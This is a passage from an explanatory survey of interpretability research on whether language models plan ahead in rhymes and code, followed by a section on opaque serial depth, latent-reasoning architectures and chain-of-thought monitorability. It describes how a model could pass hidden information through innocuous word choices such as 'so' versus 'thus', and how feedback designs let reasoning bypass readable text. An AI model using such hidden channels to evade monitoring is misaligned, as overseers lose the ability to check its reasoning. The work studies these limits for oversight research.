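They then applied the method to 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned model could solve. It classified 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. When the model was about to write the comma that introduces the sorting rule, a feature for "1" was already active. Suppressing it made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. In another task, the model had to arrange digits into the largest possible number. Suppressing a feature for "sort" before the first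 line of code made the model begin with a different variable, and it never sorted the digits.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the second criterion is easy to meet in code. Once a program takes a different path, many of its later tokens disappear, whatever the suppressed feature represented. The evidence would be more convincing if inserting a new target made the model write a working program that leads to it.

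One of the published examples also raises doubts about the method. The task was to compute the nth tetrahedral number, and the model used the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6. Nainani and colleagues traced the plan for the "2" in this formula to a feature in the first block at the word "find" in the task description. If the description has its usual wording, "find the nth tetrahedral number", the model had not yet processed "tetrahedral" at that point, so the feature can't hold a plan for this formula. Suppressing it may only have disrupted how the model processed the task.

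The base version of Gemma solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign gave the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues infer that the base model is worse than the tuned model at choosing between plans. However, they selected tasks that the tuned model could solve, so the base model could not have done better. They found no clear rule for when Gemma planned, and it sometimes switched between planning and improvising within a single program.

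### How much depends on size

The claim that planning grows with scale is based mainly on a single family of models. Using one family helps isolate the effect of size, but it was also necessary because Hanna and Ameisen had no transcoders for similarly capable models from other families.

Other studies support the general trend but not a fixed threshold. Maar and colleagues also found planning weaker in smaller models, but still present at one billion parameters. Size isn't the only factor. *Where's the Plan?* found that, in three model families, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break more easily in larger models. Yet only Gemma 3 27B used that information, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did not.

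Jacopin found an exception to the trend within Qwen3. Injecting a rhyme word's feature had a larger relative effect in the 0.6B model than in the 1.7B model, for both rhymes tested. These effects were far too small to change the text and occurred next to the rhyme word, so they provide little evidence about planning. Jacopin also warns that differences in transcoder quality can make the models themselves seem to differ. This could affect the counts of planning features in Hanna and Ameisen, since a transcoder may miss features that a model has. Transcoder quality could not affect how often the models wrote "an" or "is", so those scores are the strongest evidence that planning improves with size in this family.

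Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning develops later than forward planning because it is harder to learn. A model has to represent the coming word and also learn how that word should affect the ones before it. What it learns about articles doesn't help it write a line of verse. A small model has limited capacity, so training will first teach it whatever reduces its errors most. Articles appear in nearly every paragraph and couplets are rare, so a model would learn the planning needed to choose "an" long before it learned to plan for a rhyme. Teacher-forcing, which can discourage planning, may delay backward planning further.

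On this account, planning is a collection of separate skills that depend on what a model was trained on. A comparison of base and instruction-tuned Qwen3 models is consistent with this. The base models were slightly better at choosing "an", a task that resembles ordinary text. The tuned models were much better at choosing "is", which requires arithmetic, a focus of their later training. But Hanna and Ameisen did not test the explanation directly. Following a single model through training could test it, by showing whether the skills appear in order of how much they reduce the loss.

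The largest current models also have far more than 14 billion parameters, so the failure to find strong backward planning at 14B is weak evidence about much larger models. Repeating the experiments on those models would be difficult because few open transcoders exist for large models. The evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku prepares whole lines for a rhyme would fit the trend if that model is larger than the Qwen3 models, but Anthropic has not published its size.

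## Whether a rhyme is stored in advance or looked up when needed

Suppose a model has read "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and must add a rhyming line. The cache allows two strategies. At the line break, the model can attend to "fright", work out that the next line should end in *-ight*, perhaps even in "night", and store the result in the line break's keys and values, where later tokens can attend to it. Or it can write most of the line without preparing a rhyme, and attend back to "fright" when it needs the rhyming word.

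Storing the rhyme in advance and looking it up when needed can produce the same couplet. Both can also leave the rhyme readable at the line break, because any attention from there to "fright", the cue word that sets the rhyme, will copy some of its sound. The two strategies differ in which cached entries the later tokens depend on. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the entries at either the line break or "fright", leave the other position alone, and see which one the rhyme follows.

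### Probes at the line break

*Where's the Plan?*, by Nicole Ma and Nick Rui, makes this comparison in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. It begins with probes. As a control, Ma and Rui had the largest model in each family continue 1,200 passages of ordinary text, then trained linear probes to predict a later token from a single activation. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better at any block than guessing from how often each token occurs.

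They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines and let the models write their own. The probes had to predict the word that ended the model's line, on average eight tokens after the line break. Probes on the line break did far better than probes predicting eight tokens ahead in ordinary text. They also did far better than probes on the opening tokens of the second line, although those tokens are closer to the rhyme. The information is therefore concentrated at the end of the first line, and the tokens that follow don't carry full copies of it.

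The control shows that this signal isn't present in every activation, but it doesn't show that the model has chosen a word. A probe that picks up only the sound of "fright" would do much better than one that reads ordinary text.

The signal at the line break grows with model size. Ma and Rui measured how much better the probes performed there than at the first token of the second line, using the block with the largest difference. In Gemma 3, the gap rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, it was indistinguishable from zero in models with up to 8 billion parameters, and clearly positive only in the largest. This growth is consistent with a stored plan, but also with the line break passively picking up the cue word's sound without later tokens retrieving it from there.

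### Swapping one position at a time

To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers used activation patching on five pairs of first lines that differ only in the cue word, such as "fright" and "fear". The prompt also supplied the opening of the second line, in this case "and hoped that". They saved an activation from the "fear" version and inserted it at the same position in the "fright" version. If the model then wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", the swap had changed the rhyme. They sampled 20 completions for each pair, so every percentage below comes from 100 completions. The table shows how often swapping the activations of all blocks at one position produced the new rhyme.

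| Model | Swap at the cue word | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
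| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only the right-hand column, the swap at the line break, distinguishes the strategies. A new cue word also changes whatever the line break reads from it, so the rhyme should follow the cue word under either strategy. A swap at the line break leaves the cue word's own cache entries intact, so a model that looks back at the cue word will still find "fright" and rhyme with it. This swap had almost no effect in 13 of the 14 models. The rhyme usually followed the line break only in Gemma 3 27B, even though the original cue word was still in the cache.

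Size alone can't explain the exception, because Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B are larger. Differences in tokenization alone can't explain it either. Gemma treats the comma and the line break as separate tokens, while Qwen and Llama merge them, but the smaller Gemma 3 models split the text the same way and show no effect.

Swapping one block at a time shows how information about the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 blocks. In the early blocks, a swap at the cue word redirected the rhyme and a swap at the line break did nothing. Around block 30 this reversed. The effect at the line break peaked at block 33, where the swap redirected 63% of completions (95% interval 48% to 78%). By then the cue word's information had reached the line break, so changing the cue word came too late. Ma and Rui call this a handoff, and it happens as the activations pass up through the blocks,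 not gradually as the model writes the second line. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, swaps at the cue word remained effective across the network, and swaps at the line break had almost no effect at any block.

With only five pairs of prompts, these estimates are rough. At block 33, the rate varied from 40% to 90% between pairs, and the interval is also rough because it comes from resampling those five pairs. But the contrast between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is much too large to depend on the exact rates, and it reappeared with steering vectors computed from 1,000 first lines. Steering at the line break produced the target rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases between blocks 30 and 40 of Gemma 3 27B, and had no detectable effect in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B. Swapping in zeros or an activation from a sentence about the weather rarely produced the new rhyme, so disturbing the model is not enough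 to produce it.

### Five heads that copy the rhyme

For the rhyme to reach the line break, attention heads have to read it from the cue word. The researchers ranked the heads in blocks 27 to 45 of Gemma 3 27B by how strongly they attend from the line break to the cue word. The top three place between 95% and 99% of their attention on it. Yet replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, and replacing the top three together had almost none. Replacing the top five, three in block 28 and two in block 30, changed the rhyme in 46% of completions, about three quarters of the 63% reached by replacing the entire residual stream at the best block.

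That experiment took the heads' outputs from a complete run on the "fear" prompt, where other activations had also changed. To isolate the route from the cue word through these heads to the line break, the researchers used path patching, which takes two runs:

1. They ran the "fright" prompt with only the activation at the cue word replaced by the one from "fear", and saved what the selected heads then produced at the line break.
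2. They ran the original "fright" prompt again and inserted only those saved outputs at the line break.

In the second run, the cue word is "fright" again, and the only information about "fear" is what the selected heads carried to the line break. The rhyme still changed in 57% of completions, which is 90% of the full-stream figure. Random sets of heads had no effect. The rate fell to 47% with the top 10 heads and 32% with the top 15. With so few pairs, the difference between 46% and 57% may be noise, and the uncertainty range for the 90% figure extends past 100%.

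Replacing the outputs of feed-forward steps at the line break never redirected the rhyme, so the information arrives there through attention. The experiment doesn't show whether the line break ends up holding a sound or a word, because all five pairs change the rhyme sound. Even if attention copies only a sound, later feed-forward steps could respond to the swapped heads by turning that sound into candidate words such as "appear" and "near".

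The difference matters because a copy of the sound would help the model little. Later tokens can attend to the cue word as directly as to the line break, and they can read a result that arrives at the line break around block 30 only in the blocks above. Storage saves work if the model also does something at the line break that later tokens would otherwise have to repeat, such as finding suitable words.

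### How a look-up works

A model that looks back at the cue word when it needs a rhyme doesn't have to prepare one in advance, because the cue word's sound is available from the start. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) trained a linear probe on the token embeddings of Llama 3.2 1B. The probe identified the correct speech sounds for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% with random vectors.

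They then asked the model for words that rhyme with a given word and found a head in block 12 that attends from the end of the prompt to that word. Its output, translated into tokens, consists of similar-sounding fragments, some of them in Hindi, Arabic or Japanese script. Patching this head moved the model 48% of the way from one rhyme to another, measured by the difference in their scores, while patching the next most important component moved it 19%. Because the prompt asks for a rhyme immediately, the experiment shows how a model can look up a sound but not when it would do so in a couplet.

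In couplets, Qwen3 models look up the rhyme late. Hanna and Ameisen found that the look-up is triggered by features that typically respond two to four tokens before a line break. To test the role of attention, they identified the five attention heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell most when they suppressed these features. They then redirected only that attention to the start of the text. The models had rhymed 100% of the time on these couplets. With the attention redirected, they rhymed much less often, but still 20 to 30 percentage points more often than when the researchers suppressed the features. These heads therefore do part of the look-up, and other components must do the rest.

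Jacopin found that even in a small model, the activations at a line break can contain information about the cue word without affecting the rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, these activations differed measurably between poems that were identical except for the cue word. But swapping the activations at every block produced the new rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without a swap. The experiment could have detected a rate as low as 1.4%. Jacopin thinks the simplest explanation is that the model chooses its rhyme at the last moment, but calls this an inference from absence. The result would also be expected if the model looked back at the cue word before reaching the end of the line, since the swap didn't change that word.

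### Why the rhyme studies seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from real differences between models. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B behaved differently on the same prompts under the same intervention, and nobody has established what in their design or training causes the difference. The steering results from Maar and colleagues show the same split, with Gemma 2 9B on the same side as Gemma 3 27B.

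Other differences come from the methods. Blocking attention to a position tests whether the model can do without it, while swapping tests whether the line break or the cue word determines the rhyme when the two indicate different ones. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B still rhymed well when they blocked attention to the line break. This seems to conflict with the handoff, but the results fit together if Gemma normally relies on the line break and can fall back on the cue word. Both positions also seem to help Gemma prepare the line, because the regeneration test, which measures how well the earlier words suit the rhyme, gave the highest score when neither was blocked.

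Claude 3.5 Haiku might similarly look back at the cue word later, even if it stores candidate words at the line break. Injecting a planned word worked only at the line break, so that position can control the ending. But as Maar and colleagues point out, the Claude study did not analyse the activations on the cue word. Researchers found features representing particular words at Claude's line break, while the Gemma experiments show only that swapping activations there transferred the new rhyme sound.

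Some of the remaining disagreement comes from definitions. In most of Ma and Rui's models, the cue word meets their definition of a causally active planning site, because swapping its activation redirects the rhyme. In four of the five successful examples they print, they made the swap at the cue word within the first few blocks, where the activation represents little more than the word itself. Such a swap is nearly the same as changing "fright" to "fear" in the prompt, so it shows only that the model rhymes with the first line.

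### Whether a look-up counts as planning

Read literally, Maar and colleagues' definition of forward planning could include the sound of the cue word, even if the model doesn't use it until the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen call the whole process planning only if it includes backward planning as well.

Their requirement is useful here because where a model stores the rhyme doesn't determine whether the rhyme affects the words leading up to it. A model could copy *-ight* to the line break and not use it until the last word. Another model could store nothing at the line break and still plan, by looking back at "fright" from every token and choosing "bathed in a golden" because "light" can follow.

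By this standard, a look-up counts as planning if it happens early enough to change the words before the rhyme, and does change them. Qwen3's look-up happens too late to prepare more than a short phrase. The evidence that Gemma 3 27B prepares its lines comes from the regeneration test. Its handoff alone is not evidence of backward planning, because Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme. Smaller Llama models also scored above chance on the regeneration test, although changing the line break doesn't redirect their rhymes, so a model can apparently adapt a line to its rhyme without relying on a copy of the rhyme stored at the line break.

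The cue word supplies only a sound, so the model has to work out a particular rhyming word, such as "rabbit". It could do this once and store the answer, or work it out again at each token from the same text, and the line would look equally well planned either way. One could test for a stored word by swapping line-break activations between first lines that share a cue word but lead the model to different rhymes. The lines would need closely matched subjects, because otherwise the swap would carry over the topic along with any chosen word.

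## How much reasoning can pass between tokens without being written down

A rhyme takes only a few steps to find, so a model can do it without writing anything down, whether it stores the result or finds it again at each token. A long deduction is harder to do without writing down steps. At later tokens, the model can read a stored result only in blocks above the one that produced it. Each unwritten step therefore uses up some of the model's blocks, and the number of blocks limits the length of the chain no matter how many tokens pass.

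### Seven steps in a model with 60 blocks

Suppose a model with 60 blocks has to make a seven-step deduction, where each step takes ten blocks and needs the result of the one before. The first result appears after block 10, the second after block 20, and so on. The model can take the steps at one token or spread them over many, but even if step three happens forty tokens after step two, it can't start before block 21. The fifth result, after block 50, is the last one available to later tokens. The sixth appears after block 60, where it can affect only the choice of the next token. No blocks remain for the seventh step, so the model can't complete the deduction without writing down an intermediate result, however many tokens it processes.

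Writing something down solves the problem. If the model writes the third result as a word, that word enters the next forward pass at block 1, and the remaining four steps need only 40 blocks. In general, if each step takes $b$ of the model's $L$ blocks, a deduction with $n$ steps requires at least

$$\left\lceil \frac{n}{\lfloor L/b \rfloor} \right\rceil - 1$$

written intermediate results. That is one for the seven-step deduction and 16 for a deduction with a hundred steps.

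A model could in principle pass on an intermediate result through a word that doesn't appear to state it. For example, it could learn to write "so" when the intermediate answer is yes and "thus" when it is no. The choice would carry one bit back to block 1, and a reader would probably not notice. The limit on chains that bypass the text therefore doesn't guarantee that a person can follow the chains that go through it.

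The example's least realistic assumption is that every step takes ten blocks. Training can merge steps, so a model that has often read about someone's grandmother can identify her directly instead of first identifying the mother. Steps that don't depend on one another can also run in the same blocks. A person checking whether a string of 64 bits contains an odd number of ones would go bit by bit, which takes 63 steps. Combining the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, takes only six rounds. The number of steps in a written solution is therefore a poor guide to how many blocks a model needs.

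### Opaque serial depth

Counting blocks works well enough for comparing ordinary transformers, but in newer designs it isn't always clear what counts as a block. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use a finer unit from complexity theory. They break a network's computation into elementary operations, such as adding two numbers or applying a function to one number, and count the operations along the longest path from input to output. Adding 4,096 numbers counts as 12 operations, not 4,095, because a circuit can add them in pairs. The depth of a function $f$ is the lowest count that any circuit for it can achieve:

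$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\; \max_{P \text{ in } C}\; \text{length}(P)$$

$C$ is a circuit that computes $f$, and $P$ is a path through it. The circuit's size can grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, so it cannot store every possible answer in a table.

The next step is to mark the points in the computation that a person can read. In an ordinary language model, these are the tokens. A path ends when it reaches one of them, and the opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between readable points. For a transformer with $L$ layers, activations of $D$ numbers and a text of $T$ tokens, Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive the bound

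$$O\big(L\,(\log T + \log D)\big)$$

where $O$ means that the depth grows no faster than this expression, up to a constant factor. The $\log D$ comes from the sums inside matrix multiplications, and the $\log T$ from attention's sum over positions. Going from a thousand tokens to a million only doubles $\log T$.

Hand calculations for Google's Gemma 3 models show that the depth at the maximum text length is at most 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The bound for the larger model is $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the text length, so doubling the length adds 20 operations. The length term is this small partly because most blocks in Gemma 3 attend only to a window of recent tokens.

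These figures are upper bounds, since any circuit that computes the same function gives one and finding the shallowest is probably intractable. An automatic calculator published by the same team gives results 27% to 29% higher than the hand calculations, because it misses some ways of combining operations. Each operation is also much smaller than a step of reasoning. Gemma 3 27B has 62 blocks, so its depth of 11,662 comes to about 190 operations per block, most of them parts of long sums. The model therefore can't carry out 20,000 operations in sequence without writing a token, but it may manage only a handful of useful inferences.

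### What counts as readable

The same network can have a small depth or an enormous one, depending on which points count as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a standard in November 2026 in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. It depends on where an output comes from and not on whether anyone can understand it. A point in the computation counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

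- Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
- Developers have not added new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented tokens.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data, such as a code for its own activations.

Written reasoning passes this test even if later training has garbled it. Sheffield and colleagues designed the test this way so that a developer can calculate a model's depth before training it. As a result, the measure can't detect a model that has learned a private use for ordinary words.

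They apply the measure to a whole AI system, not just a single forward pass. A model may write for hours, save notes as text and exchange written messages with copies of itself, and its depth will still be that of one forward pass, because every loop goes through text. For a standard transformer with hidden width $d$ and text length $S$, their approximation is

$$L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

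For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 blocks and a width of 4,096, this gives a depth of 2,400 for a text of 1,024 tokens and 2,624, or 9% more, for a text 128 times as long (131,072 tokens).

Across open-weight models, depth closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Among open models with written reasoning, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. Developers have instead increased sequential computation by having models write more. Two recent models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, have more depth per layer than the rest. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning in Kimi-K3, but they attribute DeepSeek's result to a flaw in their definition of depth, which gives full weight to long sequences of operations that take very little compute.

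Little information is available about the depth of closed models. Press reports in 2026 suggested that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same blocks several times for each token. Running the whole stack $k$ times multiplies the depth by $k$. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Sheffield and colleagues point out that the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models.

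How a looped model uses its cache matters even more than the number of loops. If the first loop at one token can read what the last loop stored at the previous token, the model can keep building on its results from token to token, and the depth of its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. Pachocki's statement, as Sheffield and colleagues quote it, doesn't mention the cache.

### More tokens give more room but no longer chains

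Extra tokens can help a model even if they have no content. Each one adds another residual stream at every block, which gives the model more room to work in parallel but doesn't let it carry out a longer chain of steps that each depend on the one before.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that transformers can use this space. They trained small models to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. A list of 12 items contains 220 groups of three, and the model can check each group without knowing the result for the others. With a row of dots before the answer, the models solved problems they could not solve when they had to answer immediately. The models learned to do this only from special training data, which included worked solutions that split into independent parts.

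Wu and colleagues found a similar effect in multiplication experiments, where they padded every number with zeros to either five or ten digits, so the longer version had extra tokens that carried no information. With the longer padding, the model with ordinary training multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time, while the myopic model's accuracy fell from 39% to 5%. The myopic model's training did not reward useful computation at the zeros, and the longer input may have made it harder for attention to find the digits that matter.

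Large language models released before 2024 did not benefit from filler tokens, but newer ones do. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, tested this in *Recent LLMs Can Use Filler Tokens or Problem Repeats to Improve (No-CoT) Math Performance* by having models answer fairly easy competition math problems immediately, without written reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them, and 51% when the prompt also contained a meaningless count ("1 2 3 ..."). Repeating the problem several times helped about as much. The earliest model to show a measurable benefit was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024.

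In January 2026, Greenblatt tested models on questions that combine facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Counting to 300 before the answer raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 46% to 60% on questions with two lookups, and from 18% to 34% on questions with three. With four lookups, every model was at or near chance. GPT-4, from 2023, answered about 10% of the two-lookup questions correctly.

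A count to 300 doesn't lengthen the chain that a model can complete, so it must help in some other way. The model may use the extra positions to attempt the same lookup several times or to follow several candidates at once. Repeating the question also lets the model process the early words with the whole question already in the cache, whereas on the first reading it processes them before reaching the rest. Nobody has established which of these effects matters most.

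### Designs with a way back down

A transformer gets around the limit if its upper blocks can pass information to its lower ones by some route other than the written token. Coconut uses the simplest route, feeding the final hidden vector back in as the next input. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes how each of these "continuous thoughts" takes up its own position, so later positions can attend to it. Training starts with examples of written reasoning and gradually replaces the written steps with continuous thoughts.

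A continuous thought can also hold more information than a single word can. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) cites theoretical work that constructs a single vector representing several branches of a graph search at once. Depth, though, depends more on the loop than on the size of the vector. If the vectors don't count as readable, each one adds a full forward pass to the chain. A thousand of them in a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B would give a depth of about 2.6 million, while no open model with written reasoning exceeds 17,000.

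#### TurboConn

Tang and Lu (2026), in *Turbo Connection*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, add the downward route to existing models and keep the ordinary text. Their method, TurboConn, is a permanent version of back-patching, the experiment that moved activations from late blocks to early ones by hand. At token $i$, a lower layer $l$ receives an extra contribution from a higher layer $s$ at an earlier token:

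$$h_l^{(i)} = \text{Block}_l(\dots) + \alpha\, \mathcal{D}\big(h_s^{(i-g)}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a learned linear map and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The number $g$ is the size of the groups of tokens that the model processes together. With $g=1$, the longest chain in a text of $k$ tokens grows from $L$ layers to $kL$. A larger $g$ shortens the chain to $kL/g$ but leaves more of the work parallel. Each model has between 15 and 45 such connections.

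The sequential processing slows training. With groups of four, a training step on one task took 4.9 times as long as usual. Generating an answer takes little extra time, because a model already produces tokens one at a time.

Tang and Lu fine-tuned three models to answer without written reasoning.

| Task | Model | Ordinary | With TurboConn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even number of ones, up to 70 digits | Qwen3 1.7B | 53.8% | 100% |
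| | Llama 3.2 1B | 92.9% | 100% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 100% |
| Arithmetic with up to 30 numbers | Qwen3 1.7B | 36.1% | 45.8% |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | 38.2% | 42.7% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% | 51.9% |
| School mathematics problems | Qwen3 1.7B | 15.9% | 20.3% |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | 7.2% | 8.3% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 23.9% | 24.8% |

The jump from 53.8% to 100% is weaker evidence that a lack of depth limits how well language models reason than the TurboConn paper claims. Combining 70 digits in pairs takes only seven rounds, and the smallest Llama model already reached 92.9% without any downward connections. Qwen3 1.7B therefore probably failed without them because it didn't learn a method that would have fitted into its layers. The connections allow a simpler method, going through the digits one at a time and keeping a running result. Another experiment supports this reading, because Llama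 3.1 8B with TurboConn learned the task from strings of at most ten digits and remained perfect on strings of up to 30, while the ordinary version did much worse on longer strings.

The arithmetic task comes closer to testing depth. With TurboConn, Qwen3 1.7B did as well as the ordinary Qwen3 8B, which scored 45.6%. The gains on the school problems were small, perhaps because those problems depend more on understanding the question than on long calculations.

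#### Full-bandwidth transformers

Fine-tuning can only show what a downward route adds to a model that grew up without one. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, introduced the route during pretraining instead, in models with one billion parameters and up to 400 billion training tokens. The model still writes an ordinary token at every step, but its next input combines that token's vector $e_t$ with the final hidden vector from the step before:

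$$u_t = \left(W^H h_{t-1}\right) \odot \sigma\!\left(W^G e_t\right)$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and $\sigma$ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1. The token thus controls how much of each entry in the hidden vector gets through. The extra computation is less than 1% of a forward pass.

Training is difficult because each position now needs the finished output of the one before. Wang and colleagues approximate the loop by processing the whole text in parallel several times, each time feeding in the previous pass's outputs, shifted one position to the right. They spent 75% of one training run on ordinary single passes, 22% on double passes and 3% on triple passes. The triple passes kept the feedback stable even over a thousand passes, whereas without them it became unstable when it ran for longer than in training.

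The resulting models matched or came close to ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. In some settings they also wrote shorter reasoning before answering, which would make sense if the hidden vector carries some of the intermediate results.

Wang and colleagues stress that feedback leaves the total depth of writing an answer unchanged. An ordinary model that writes $T$ tokens also performs a chain of about $T \times L$ steps, because each token feeds into the next, but that chain has to pass through a single token after every forward pass. With feedback, the chain can also continue through a vector that nobody can read directly, so the opaque depth grows from $L$ to $T \times L$.

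It is uncertain whether these models learn to use such long chains. Three passes connect a position only to the next two, so training never directly rewarded silent calculation over a hundred tokens. The shorter reasoning could come from a model that passes a few useful numbers from each token to the next.

Several papers from November 2026 develop the idea. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* adds the previous hidden vector to the token's vector instead of using the token as a gate, and compares the benefit of extra passes with the training compute they require. *Attention Latent Feedback* also feeds the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward steps into the next token's computation, at the same depth or lower. In *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, a small extra network determines at each step whether the model writes a token or feeds its hidden vector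 straight back. The number of silent steps in a row can therefore vary, whereas Coconut fixes it in advance.

#### DiffusionGemma

Google's DiffusionGemma has a downward route for a different reason. It fills a block of text with random tokens and revises all of them at once, in up to 48 passes, instead of writing from left to right. Each pass gives the next one the current tokens and, for every position, an average of the vectors of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. People can read the tokens but can't read the averages directly.

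Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated the depth both ways. If the averages count as unreadable, the depth is at most 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model with the same base architecture. If they count as readable, it is 23,571, only 1.1 times as much. The larger figure assumes all 48 passes, but in practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which cuts the depth to about a third. (The figure for the ordinary model, 21,235, comes from the automatic calculator, so one can't compare it directly with the limit of 17,000 that Sheffield and colleagues found.)

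To decide between the two figures, Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from the averages by keeping only the eight most probable tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 3%. In both cases the model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science. With the probability cutoff, most of the remaining tokens were the word that finally appeared at that position, a word that appeared nearby, or a word with a similar meaning. So DiffusionGemma seems to use the averages mainly to pass on guesses about the text.

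Sheffield and colleagues still class DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model, because the averages are a kind of data that didn't start out as text. Their classification concerns what the downward route would allow, whereas the experiment shows how one trained model uses it on these tests. Engels and colleagues warn that a different training method, such as large amounts of reinforcement learning, could make the intermediate states much harder to read.

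| Design | What returns to the lowest blocks | Longest unreadable chain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | The written token | One forward pass |
| Coconut | The final hidden vector | One pass per continuous thought |
| TurboConn | Vectors from several layers | One pass per group of tokens |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | The token and the final hidden vector | One pass per token written |
| DiffusionGemma | The tokens and averages of token vectors | Up to 48 passes, or one if the averages are readable |

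### What models can do without writing in late 2026

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the companies that build the most advanced models, still stated in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* that standard architectures can't perform long sequences of reasoning without writing them down. That remains true of reasoning too long to fit in one forward pass, but the amount of reasoning that models can do within a single pass has been growing.

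Greenblatt estimated in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5, without writing out its reasoning, could solve half of the mathematics problems that take a skilled student about three and a half minutes. The length of problem that models could solve this way had been doubling roughly every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long people would need, so the trend is more reliable than the number of minutes.

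The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning (*How AI Systems Are Becoming Harder to Monitor*). An OpenAI study from November 2026 found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining (*What Affects Chain-of-Thought Monitorability across the Model Lifecycle?*).

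In informal tests from autumn 2026, models read a long list of small operations on a few variables and had to give the final value immediately. Even on versions designed to defeat statistical shortcuts, GPT-6 Astra handled about three times as many operations as any other model tested. This doesn't prove that Astra has a hidden loop. One version used only swaps, and a model can combine swaps in pairs, just as it can bits, so a list of 64 needs only six rounds.

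If Pachocki's statement is right, models' ability to reason without writing has grown much more since GPT-4 than their depth has. This could be because better pretraining gives a model more facts and methods that it can apply in a single step, or because larger models can follow more possibilities in parallel. Earlier models may also have used their depth badly, since on the two-step questions a result often arrived too late for the blocks that needed it. Depth limits how long an unwritten chain of reasoning can be, but a model can improve a great deal before it reaches that limit.

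### Long deductions and simple plans

The limit rules out calculations in which many steps depend on one another and no shortcut exists, including some kinds of planning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a classic result about Markov decision processes, a standard model of making a series of choices with uncertain outcomes. Under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit can solve the general problem of finding the best choices. An ordinary transformer would therefore need to write down some of its work to solve a large problem of this type.

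Choosing a rhyme word, a topic or an answer to a multiple-choice question is much easier. If a model with 60 blocks settles on "rabbit" by block 30, the first token after that and the thousandth both have 30 blocks in which to use the choice. A model can therefore follow a simple plan over any distance that its attention covers.

The model can also adapt its plan to what it has written, since new words enter at block 1. But it can't keep revising the plan indefinitely based on reasoning it hasn't written down, because it has a fixed number of blocks. If it replaces "rabbit" with "habit" because of something it worked out but didn't write, the new choice is computed in a higher block than the old one, and each further revision of this kind must be computed in a higher block still.
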